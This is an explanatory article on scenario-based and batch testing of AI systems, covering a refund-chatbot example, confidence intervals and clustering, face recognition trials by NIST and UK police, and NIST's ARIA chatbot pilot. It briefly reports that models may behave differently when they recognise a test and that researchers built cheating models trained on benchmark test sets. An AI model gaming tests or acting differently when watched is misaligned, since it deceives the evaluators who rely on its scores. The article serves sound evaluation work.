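# Scenario-based and batch testing of AI systems before deployment

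## What scenarios, test cases and batches are, and how many are needed

Scenario-based and batch testing is a way to check an AI system before releasing it to the public. The system's makers describe situations it will or might encounter, turn them into concrete inputs, run the system on all of them and count how often it goes wrong. Developers and buyers of face recognition, automated cars, medical chatbots and customer-service agents all test this way, and they use the count to decide whether to release, repair or drop the system.

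The approach comes from ordinary software testing, but it is harder to apply to AI systems. A program that adds sales tax to an invoice gives the same answer every time, and a programmer can read the code to see how it will handle a new invoice. A language model may answer the same question in two different ways, and nobody can reliably work out from its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) how it will respond to an unfamiliar sentence. Testers therefore have to rely on a sample of cases, and they have to consider where the cases came from, how many there are, and how far the results apply to other users' conversations.

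A test case is one input or situation given to the system, with a rule for judging its behaviour. A scenario is a described situation, with actors, conditions and a goal, from which testers make one or more test cases. A batch is a set of test cases that testers run together under fixed settings and summarise in rates. One such rate is the failure rate, the share of cases in which the system does something it should not. A test suite is a collection of cases that the system's makers maintain and rerun on each new version. A grader judges the outputs, and may be a fixed rule, a program, a person or another model.

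### From a feared failure to a release rule

Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot to handle refunds. Its policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery, and only staff may make exceptions. The chatbot can look up orders and send money back without asking anyone, so it is an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools and chooses its own next step. The shop fears that the chatbot will pay refunds the policy forbids.

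The fear is realistic. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an automated search through transcripts of agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models). Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of failure across all the models.

The team turns the fear into a scenario. A customer received headphones 41 days ago and wants her money back, claiming that someone on the phone promised her an exception. The test cases vary the details. She is polite in one, threatens a bad review in another, and writes in broken English in a third. The price ranges from 15 to 400 euros, and the delivery date is as recent as 31 days ago. To pass any of these cases, the bot must not have promised a refund, and the order database must show none at the end. The team also writes cases in which the parcel came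 29 days ago and the customer is owed a refund, because otherwise a bot that refused everyone would get full marks.

After some weeks of this, the team has two batches. The ordinary batch has 500 cases, ten variants of each of 50 scenarios taken from the shop's old customer emails. The forbidden-refund batch has 300 cases, each written from scratch, in which the only correct outcome is no refund. Every case runs against the same model version, with the same instructions, policy text and sampling settings. A program compares the database with the expected result, and a second model checks the replies for promises. Graders like these make errors, so people check a sample of the verdicts.

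The team writes down its release rule before running any tests. The bot goes live if the lower end of the 95% interval around its score on the ordinary batch is at least 80%, and if it pays no refunds in the forbidden-refund batch. If the team set the rule later, a manager who had already seen a 78% could argue that 75% was a sensible bar. Other sciences call this early commitment preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, counts it as best practice. In the guide's strict version, evaluators review and approve the experiments and draft the report of results before they start work on the model.

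The guide recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on separate cases from those used for the reported score, and it lists failure to do this among the most common and most consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests two to five cases for initial experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. If the shop had 500 cases in total, this split would leave 100 to 150 for the final evaluation, with a margin of error of six or seven percentage points either side. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and for a release decision it seems better to fix the size of the evaluation set first and tune on the remaining cases. The shop's figures of 500 and 300 count only cases that nobody used for tuning.

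Training on the test itself is an extreme breach of the separation. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes how its researchers built cheating models by training them on the published test sets of a ten-scenario benchmark. Anyone can do the same with a public test, either deliberately or by collecting training data carelessly, so the shop has good reason to keep its cases private.

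### What different testers mean by "scenario"

People who test language models, cars and agents all use the word, and they count different things with it.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) describes a scenario as a use case defined by a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about medical texts in English. HELM crosses 16 core scenarios with seven categories of metric, including accuracy, to form a grid of up to 112 cells. Earlier benchmarks consisted of particular choices of scenario and metric, whereas HELM starts with a taxonomy of what one might want to measure and selects from it, so readers can see what was not measured. The refund shop could draw up a similar, smaller grid, with rows for refund requests in English and delivery questions in Polish, and columns for correctness, politeness and speed. An empty cell would make it easy to notice if,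 for example, correctness had not been tested for the Polish questions.

Each HELM-style scenario is based on a dataset. *VHELM* (2024), which extends the method to models that take images as well as text, defines a dataset as a set of instances, each pairing a prompt with a reference for judging the response. It notes that people sometimes use "dataset" and "scenario" as synonyms. A scenario in this sense can contain hundreds of test cases.

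For engineers of automated cars, a scenario is a physical situation with adjustable parameters. For example, when a car in the next lane cuts in ahead, the parameters are the gap, the two cars' speeds and the grip of the road. Each choice of values is a separate test case. Because the parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many test cases, and engineers can search them for the values beyond which the car brakes too late. Finding that boundary is more useful to them than an average over all cut-ins.

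A scenario for an agent is an episode in which the agent talks with a simulated user, a language model playing the customer. The simulated user makes a request, and the agent answers, looks something up, and perhaps moves money. The simulated user's next message depends on what the agent has just done. Two runs of the same test case can therefore diverge at the second message, and the grader has to judge the final state, the steps that led to it, or both. Other sources use "scenario" even more loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) refers to three "evaluation scenarios" in its ARIA pilot, to which participants submitted whole applications.

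The number of scenarios is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one. Sixteen scenarios in HELM's sense make a broad benchmark, but sixteen single conversations, each with one customer, cover very little.

### What a batch is a test of

The shop's ordinary batch tests performance. Its cases resemble the traffic the shop expects, and the result estimates how often the bot will get things right. A robustness test changes something in a case that should make no difference, such as the phrasing, the order of the fields in a database record or the speed of the connection, and checks whether the outcome changes. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped with a timed-out connection or a malformed response but failed when someone reworded the request.

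The forbidden-refund batch tests for a known failure mode. The testers chose its cases because they expect trouble there, so its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate across all customers. Suppose the bot failed 10% of those cases, and one real conversation in 200 is of that type. The expected rate of wrongful refunds would then be one in 2,000 conversations. A single score pooled from all 800 cases in the two batches would reflect neither the shop's ordinary traffic nor its exposure to pushy customers, and it would change whenever somebody added more hard cases.

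All of these tests raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when the link between a task and the quality behind it is weak. If the refund bot's grader looked only at the database, it would pass a bot that issued the correct refund while telling the customer that she would get nothing. If all 50 scenarios came from emails, which people write in full sentences with the order number at the top, the batch would measure how well the bot handles emails, even though customers will use it through a chat window.

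The International Network advises evaluators to define the quality precisely before choosing tests, say what they leave out, and measure the quality's components separately. It also warns that deciding to automate grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. A program can check a database in a millisecond, but a reader has to judge whether a system "explained the decision so that the customer understood it". A related worry is external validity, whether results hold outside test conditions. Recent models complicate this because their behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests a test. According to the guide, a model may recognise a test without saying so.

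Coverage is how much of the range of situations and failure types a suite exercises, and a valid test can have very little of it. Suppose refund requests differ in reason for return (five kinds), time since delivery (four bands), method of payment (three), language (two) and manner of the customer (five). That makes 600 combinations, and 50 scenarios can cover at most 50 of them, or 8%. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values from different factors at least once, which takes at least 25 cases here. Both goals cover only the differences that somebody thought to list, so even testing all 600 combinations would miss a customer who pastes a forged email from the manager into the chat.

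### How wide the margin is

The bot gets 425 of the 500 cases in the ordinary batch right, a score of 85%. How far could its true rate be from that?

Until recently few people in the field asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that developers print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead is more than luck. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed treating an evaluation as an experiment. The questions in it are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, and the tester wants the average over that population. For right-or-wrong cases the standard error, the typical distance between the score and that average, is

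$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $p$ the observed share and $n$ the number of independent cases. For 85% and 500 this gives 1.6 points. A 95% interval, made by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions, reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side. That is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from about 82% to 88%. The lower end is above 80%, and on this half of the release rule the bot passes.

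It should not pass, because the 500 cases are not independent. They are 50 scenarios with ten variants each. If the bot misreads the policy on gifts, it will tend to fail most of the ten gift cases together, and the tenth failure adds little to what the team knew after the second. A standard correction from survey sampling handles this. Let $m$ be the number of variants per scenario and $r$ the correlation between results within a scenario, which is 0 if the variants behave like unrelated cases and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. The variance grows by the design effect

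$$1 + (m-1)r$$

which for ten variants and a correlation of 0.3 is 3.7. The 500 cases carry as much information as 135 independent ones. The interval is now 6 points to each side, from 79% to 91%, and the bot fails the release rule on the same 425 correct answers.

Is 0.3 a fair guess? Miller's real measurements on Anthropic models allow a check. One of his examples, MGSM, puts each of 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages, so it has the same ten-to-one shape as the shop's batch. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the one that allows for the grouping was 1.62. Working backwards through the design effect, that is a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only a tenth larger. So the correlation varies a lot from test to test,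 and a team is better off estimating it from its own results than borrowing a figure. Miller's formula does this directly. In its shortest form, it adds up how far the cases of each group lie above or below the overall mean, squares each group's total, and divides the sum of the squares by $n^2$:

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g D_g^2}$$

Here $D_g$ is the total for group $g$. If cases in a group tend to fail together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the error grows.

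The design effect also shows where to spend effort. The table assumes a score of 85% and a correlation of 0.3 throughout.

| Scenarios | Variants of each | Total cases | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | ±3.3 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 | ±6.0 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 | ±5.5 points |

Using ten times as many variants of the same 50 scenarios improves precision by only half a point. However many variants the team adds, the equivalent number of independent cases can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by the correlation, which is 167 here. A language model can now produce a hundred rewordings of a complaint in a minute, but new scenarios are scarce.

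All these intervals assume that the cases were drawn at random. Usually they weren't, and no formula can correct for that. The shop's team, for example, picked 50 emails that looked interesting. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, has testers specify whether they are claiming benchmark accuracy, which is performance on this fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same questions differently next time, so the interval is narrower. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy. The shop needs generalized accuracy, because its customers won't send the same 500 messages it tested. Its estimate would be more reliable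 if it drew its scenarios at random from last year's mail.

### Small batches, and batches with no failures

The square-root formula rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations for which they knew the true score. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer cases they contained it less often. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, was no better.

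The formula works poorly on a batch of 20 cases. If the bot gets 17 right, its score is again 85%, but the formula gives an interval from 69% to 101%, which extends past the highest possible score. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 64% to 95%. On 500 independent cases the two methods agree to within about a third of a point, so the paper disagrees with Miller less than its title suggests, since he was writing about evaluations with large numbers of questions. But expensive expert-written tests often have only tens of cases. Intervals are even harder to estimate when the cases are grouped. In the simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right size across all the small samples, so the shop's own figure of 6 points is approximate too.

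The bot issues no refunds in the 300 cases of the forbidden-refund batch. The formula doesn't work here, because an observed failure rate of zero makes $p(1-p)$ zero and shrinks the interval to a point, which wrongly suggests the team has proved that the bot never errs.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean cases in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ still compatible with no failures, at the usual 5% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is very nearly $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 cases produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The Bayesian formula in Bowyer and colleagues' paper, which starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely, also gives about 1%.

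Whether 1% is good enough depends on the shop. If it gets 2,000 forbidden requests a month, it could be paying 20 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. This is also why nobody can quickly prove a car safe just by driving it. The zero-failure rule can also reject a bot whose true failure rate is below 1%. A bot with a true rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure, and one with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance. The team should work out these chances before it sets the rule, while there is still time to write more cases.

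If the bot had failed two cases and the team had reworded its instructions until both passed, a clean second run on the same 300 cases would no longer support the 1% limit, because the team would have fitted the bot to the test. The team would need fresh cases. If the 300 cases were really 30 scenarios in ten versions each, the limit would be closer to 4%, given a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same scenario. The limit also applies only to the kind of customer in the batch, so a batch of 300 customers with late parcels sets no limit on the failure rate for the forged email.

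### Running the same case again

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of one) a probability, and the software around it then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most probable one. The International Network notes that outputs still vary at this setting, for instance because the provider's computers process requests together in groups whose make-up changes. With an agent, the differences compound, because one odd word in the first reply can lead the customer to send a different second message.

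Running each case several times averages this noise out. It does nothing about the other source of error, the choice of cases. Miller separates the two:

$$Var(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(Var(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

$Var(x)$ is how much the cases differ in difficulty for this model, $E[\sigma^2]$ is the average noise from run to run on a single case, and $K$ is the number of runs per case. More runs per case shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and an infinite number would cut it by two thirds. Under the same assumption, if the shop can run 500 conversations, running 100 cases five times each gives a margin of 6.7 points, while running 500 different cases once each gives 4.4.

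Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. The customers will talk to the bot at its normal setting, so the tester would be measuring a different system. Lowering the temperature may not even steady the scores. In one of his examples, setting it to zero removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether failures are systematic. Princeton University researchers, who tested 14 models with five runs of each task, argue that an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time, and that the difference matters a great deal in use. If the refund bot always fails with gift cards, the shop can send those refunds to a human, but if it fails on a random 15% of all refunds, the shop can't tell which ones to send. The researchers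 object that NIST's draft guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That is right for estimating a rate, where new scenarios are usually a better use of the budget, but identifying systematic failures requires running the same case again.

In an example from NIST's statistical report from February, the models tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, models tended to get the same result each time they answered a given question, but results varied a good deal from question to question. On the logic problems, the models were less consistent on any one question, and results varied less between questions.

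### Comparing two versions

A month later the shop has a new version of the bot, which scores 88% on the ordinary batch against the old version's 85%. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the cases are independent. If the team compares the two percentages as if they came from separate tests, the margin of error on the difference is 4.2 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

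But both versions answered the same 500 cases, so the team can compare them case by case. Suppose 25 cases that the old version failed now pass, and 10 that used to pass now fail. The other 465 came out the same, so variation in how hard they are no longer affects the comparison. The difference is still 3 points, but the margin of error falls to 2.3, so the gain is now distinguishable from zero. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance, and it works whenever two models tend to do badly on the same questions, as they usually do. The case-by-case results are also more useful than any percentage because they identify the ten cases that the new version broke. Someone should read those, because if eight of them are refunds to the wrong account, a 3-point gain doesn't make up for the harm.

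Miller uses two fictional models to show how far scores alone can mislead a buyer. "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. But when the models are compared question by question, taking into account how the questions are grouped, only Galleon's win, on 5,000 questions, is reliable. Both of Dreadnought's wins are within the noise, one of them because the benchmark has only 164 questions.

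The same reasoning gives the batch size in advance. In Miller's example, a paired comparison needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, so he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The 969 figure depends on his assumptions about how much the two models' scores vary and agree, which a team with old results can replace with its own estimates. If the batch size is fixed, the formula gives the smallest difference the batch can reliably detect. For 198 questions, he gets 13 points with one answer to each question and 7.5 points with ten, so that batch is too small to reliably detect a 3-point improvement.

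### Official guidance in 2026

Much of this statistical advice is only now reaching official documents. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network's guide, which followed in July, builds on the draft and recommends that evaluators report uncertainty with every result, use power analysis to choose the number of cases where possible, and keep full logs.

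The guide covers only part of what the refund shop needs. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and it doesn't explain how to build new ones. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but it doesn't cover the problems specific to agents. It also leaves out how to measure the likelihood that a model will behave in a given way, which is close to what the forbidden-refund batch is for. NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, is closer to what the shop needs. According to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American standards body ANSI, the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October.

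## Face recognition: stored photographs, volunteers and police use

The refund shop writes its test cases at a desk, but its customers will use the bot in kitchens and on trains. Makers of biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, voices or fingerprints, faced the same difference between test conditions and real use decades ago. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations, and the international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, still uses these terms.

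A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored images that their developers must not have seen. Every algorithm gets the same photographs, so testers can rank many algorithms and repeat the test later to measure progress. In the FERET tests of 1996–97, research groups developed their systems on one set of faces and then had to process 3,816 images that the organisers had held back. Changes in lighting and the time between two photographs of a person significantly affected the results. This kind of test doesn't measure how the camera, a crowd or people who won't look up would affect a system in use.

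A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including its camera, on volunteers in a mock setting, such as the entrance to a secure room. It can expose a badly placed camera, which a test on stored images can't. But each system takes its own pictures, so no two systems get quite the same data, and nobody can repeat the test exactly.

An operational evaluation measures one system doing one job, for example checking the people who enter a particular building. Only this kind of test includes the real users, but the testers often don't know who those users are. If a wanted man walks past a police camera and the system misses him, the records don't show the miss.

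### Two errors and one threshold

A face recognition algorithm gives any two photographs a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the system treats a pair that scores above it as the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of one person score below it.

Suppose an office door compares each arriving face with the photograph on a staff card. Ten employees try their own cards and score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.66. Ten strangers try stolen cards. Three of them score 0.78, 0.71 and 0.64, and the rest score below 0.60. With the threshold at 0.80, the door keeps out every stranger but turns away three employees, so the false match rate is 0% and the false non-match rate is 30%. At 0.70 it admits two strangers and turns away one employee (20%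 and 10%). At 0.60 it admits three strangers and every employee (30% and 0%). No threshold eliminates both errors, because one stranger scores higher than two of the employees.

The right setting depends on the use. A bank that doesn't want to annoy customers at its cash machines will accept more false matches than someone guarding a secure area will. Phillips and colleagues also point out that systems are hard to compare when their makers report results at different false-alarm rates.

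Searching a database adds another complication, because each search involves many comparisons. If a comparison with a stranger produces a false match with probability $f$, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ strangers is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is one in a million, this is 0.1% for a list of 1,000 people and 16% for a list of 180,000. The error rate of a search is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the threshold and the size of the database.

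### NIST's tests on millions of photographs

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Three of the four image collections complied well with photographic standards. The fourth did not, because the people taking the pictures had limited time and no control over the surroundings. The batch was large enough to measure errors that occur once in 100,000 comparisons, which no group of volunteers could be.

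NIST wanted to find out whether accuracy depends on who is in the picture. *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini, had already made this a pressing question for the industry. In its summary, NIST reported that accuracy varied widely by age, sex, and race or country of birth. The mugshots came with a record of race, but for other collections NIST had to use country of birth as a rough substitute.

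Those algorithms are now at least seven years old. According to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, from February 2026, the top 16 algorithms in NIST's current ranking each miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when false positives are held at 0.3%. Fixing one error rate and comparing the other avoids the problem Phillips and colleagues raised. A buyer still has to check which version it owns, because a vendor's good results in 2026 don't apply to software a police force installed years earlier.

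### Actors and street cameras in Essex

Tests with volunteers can also produce high scores. ID Tech Wire reports that the vendor Paravision achieved a 100% identification rate for Asian, Black and White people, and for both sexes, in testing by the US Department of Homeland Security. If a group had only 30 people, its true miss rate could still be almost one in ten, by the rule of three.

A trial in England shows how far results with live participants can differ from results on a stored dataset. Essex Police used live face recognition software from the Israeli firm Corsight. Cameras scan passers-by, and the system alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software (NPL, 2026), and the University of Cambridge studied the force's own set-up. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial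 recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives both sets of results at the same threshold, 55 on Corsight's scale.

NPL tested Corsight's software on the dataset from its earlier test of another company's system. The software found 89% of the people it should have found. It raised a false alarm for one face in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and for one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. The false alarm rate therefore rose in proportion to the watchlist's size, as the formula predicts for rare errors. In the experiment with paid actors, the system identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, and false identifications were again extremely rare.

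The actors' trial falls between a scenario and an operational evaluation, because the people were playing a part but the system and its settings were the force's own. Essex Police (2026) notes that both studies found that environmental conditions had an effect, which could plausibly explain the 38-point gap. The researchers could measure misses only because they knew which actors were on the list.

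Ordinary police records don't show how many wanted people a live face recognition system misses. POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. Ten false alerts in a year is a strong result, but the count of alerts would look just as good if the cameras had missed half the wanted people who passed them.

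The two Essex studies also reached different conclusions about ethnicity. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. In NPL's test, the system also identified a higher share of Black men (94%) than white men (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because a non-significant gap of eight points is weak evidence that there is no gap. Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge report, while it waited for NPL's.

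The force had earlier taken its planned threshold, "0.6 or above", from NPL's test of software by NEC, a different vendor. Different algorithms score on different scales, so a safe threshold for one can't be carried over to another. The NEC test, NPL (2023), covered three uses of the Metropolitan and South Wales forces' system: live cameras, searches with a photograph after a crime, and checks that an officer starts on a phone.

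### The police national database

British police also search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, and the software returns a list of the most similar faces. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the algorithm and published NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* in December 2025.

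NPL followed ISO/IEC 19795 and classes its work as a technology evaluation. It used photographs of 401 people, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. They posed for custody-style pictures, took selfies, and were photographed with phones and cameras indoors and outdoors. NPL added one custody-style picture of each person to a database of about 180,000 real custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity, and ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. It ran another 3,914 after removing the matching picture, so that any result above the threshold was an error.

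With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person isn't in the database. The table gives NPL's results at five thresholds. The second column is the share of searches that found the right person, and the others are the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
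|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate is 2.7%, but the rate for Black women is 9.9%. A breakdown by ethnicity alone would have shown 5.5% for Black people and missed the large difference between women and men among them. The 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points because the group contained only 60 women, but the difference from white women is too large to be explained by chance. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the software finds a smaller share of Black people (87%) than of white people (91%) or Asian people (98%).

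The people at risk from a false positive are those in the database who resemble the person in the picture, since they may become suspects. NPL argues that the mix of people police search for can affect them more than the algorithm's bias does. When it reweighted its results to match arrest figures, Black women's share of the wrong top results at a threshold of 0.70 fell from 37% to 9%. Yet Black women account for only about 1% of arrests, while white men account for 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong results. Reweighting changes the size of the groups but doesn't remove the algorithm's bias. The real shares will also differ because NPL's database held equal numbers of each group, and the arrest figures suggest that the police database doesn't.

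The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the database. It also says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. In NPL's table, the algorithm reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where results differ most between groups.

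The summary also describes the aim as understanding the algorithm in operational environments, which a technology evaluation can do only in part. NPL's pictures were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while CCTV stills are often less clear. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so NPL's rates can't simply be applied to police searches. At a threshold of 0.80, a crude use of the formula for larger databases would raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 10% for white women, and from 9.9% to nearly 100% for Black women. The real figures are probably lower, because blurred pictures score lower and false matches cluster on certain faces.

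Police leaders had known of the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that NPL's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. The council and the Home Office refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in use.

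The forces' complaint is worth considering, because some of the lost results may have been real suspects. On NPL's photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 misses only 8% of the right people, whereas the change in police use cut the number of searches that returned a result by three quarters. Either most of the lost results were matches to the wrong people, or real crime pictures score so much lower than NPL's that the higher threshold also removed many correct ones. To find out which, police would have needed to record how many of the leads proved correct.

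The Home Office responded to NPL's report by pointing to its manual safeguards. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match, and police must find other evidence before they act. NPL had not tested whether these checks correct the bias. Police reissued their guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

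The inspectorate has since found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity, which it does not. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests to the chiefs' council from searches of the national database. But New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. A single arrest can't establish an error rate, but it shows that human checks can miss a wrong match.

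A newer algorithm may remove much of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police database runs a 2020 version of Cognitec's algorithm, which the company has updated several times since. NPL has also tested the planned replacement, made by Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the new algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. The police will still have to choose one of those settings and keep to it.

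### Chatbots tested in three ways

NIST tried a similar combination of tests on chatbots in the ARIA pilot mentioned earlier. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven applications from five organisations. Each of the three scenarios was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, just as another system might have to protect private data. Meal Planner tested whether it respected a user's diet, and Pathfinder tested whether it invented travel information.

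NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check claimed abilities. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, and in field testing they use it normally. Model testing resembles a technology evaluation. Field testing is closer to a scenario evaluation than an operational one, because participants received a task and instructions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes an online qualifying round for the red teaming, which was run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States.

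Seven people annotated 508 conversations. An application broke the rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information. The annotators often found this hard to judge. Of 964 annotations in the uncalibrated set, 185 recorded a violation, 445 recorded none, and in 111 cases the annotator couldn't tell. The calibrated set contained 49 violations and 218 results with no violation.

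NIST combined the annotations with users' questionnaire answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. It published three examples.

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

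The overall score in each row equals the worst of the three levels, and the worst level is different each time. Fixed prompts alone would have made application A look much safer than it did under attack, and application C much worse than it did with ordinary users. These differences are suggestive at best, since application C's 6.30 comes from eight prompts, all about the same Fourth of July barbecue. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), who explain the scoring method in *Branching Out*, consider it better suited to describing systems than to comparing them until it can express uncertainty. After the testing was over, NIST decided which annotation and questionnaire items would count towards the score, although it may build that choice into the design in future.

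Users and annotators sometimes disagreed about risk. In field testing of the meal planner, users' answers produced a risk score of 2.03, while annotators' labels produced 3.56. For TV Spoilers, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 against 3.58. The field-testing score averages the two, so a chatbot that satisfies users but ignores their allergies could get the same score as one that annoys them but gives them a correct recipe.

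## Text classifiers: test suites organised by capability

The face recognition tests broke their results down by who was in the photograph. Testers of text classifiers can break results down by the ability each sentence requires, such as understanding the word "not". A text classifier assigns each text to one of a few categories. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a review or a tweet positive, negative or neutral, and companies use such programs to follow what customers write about them.

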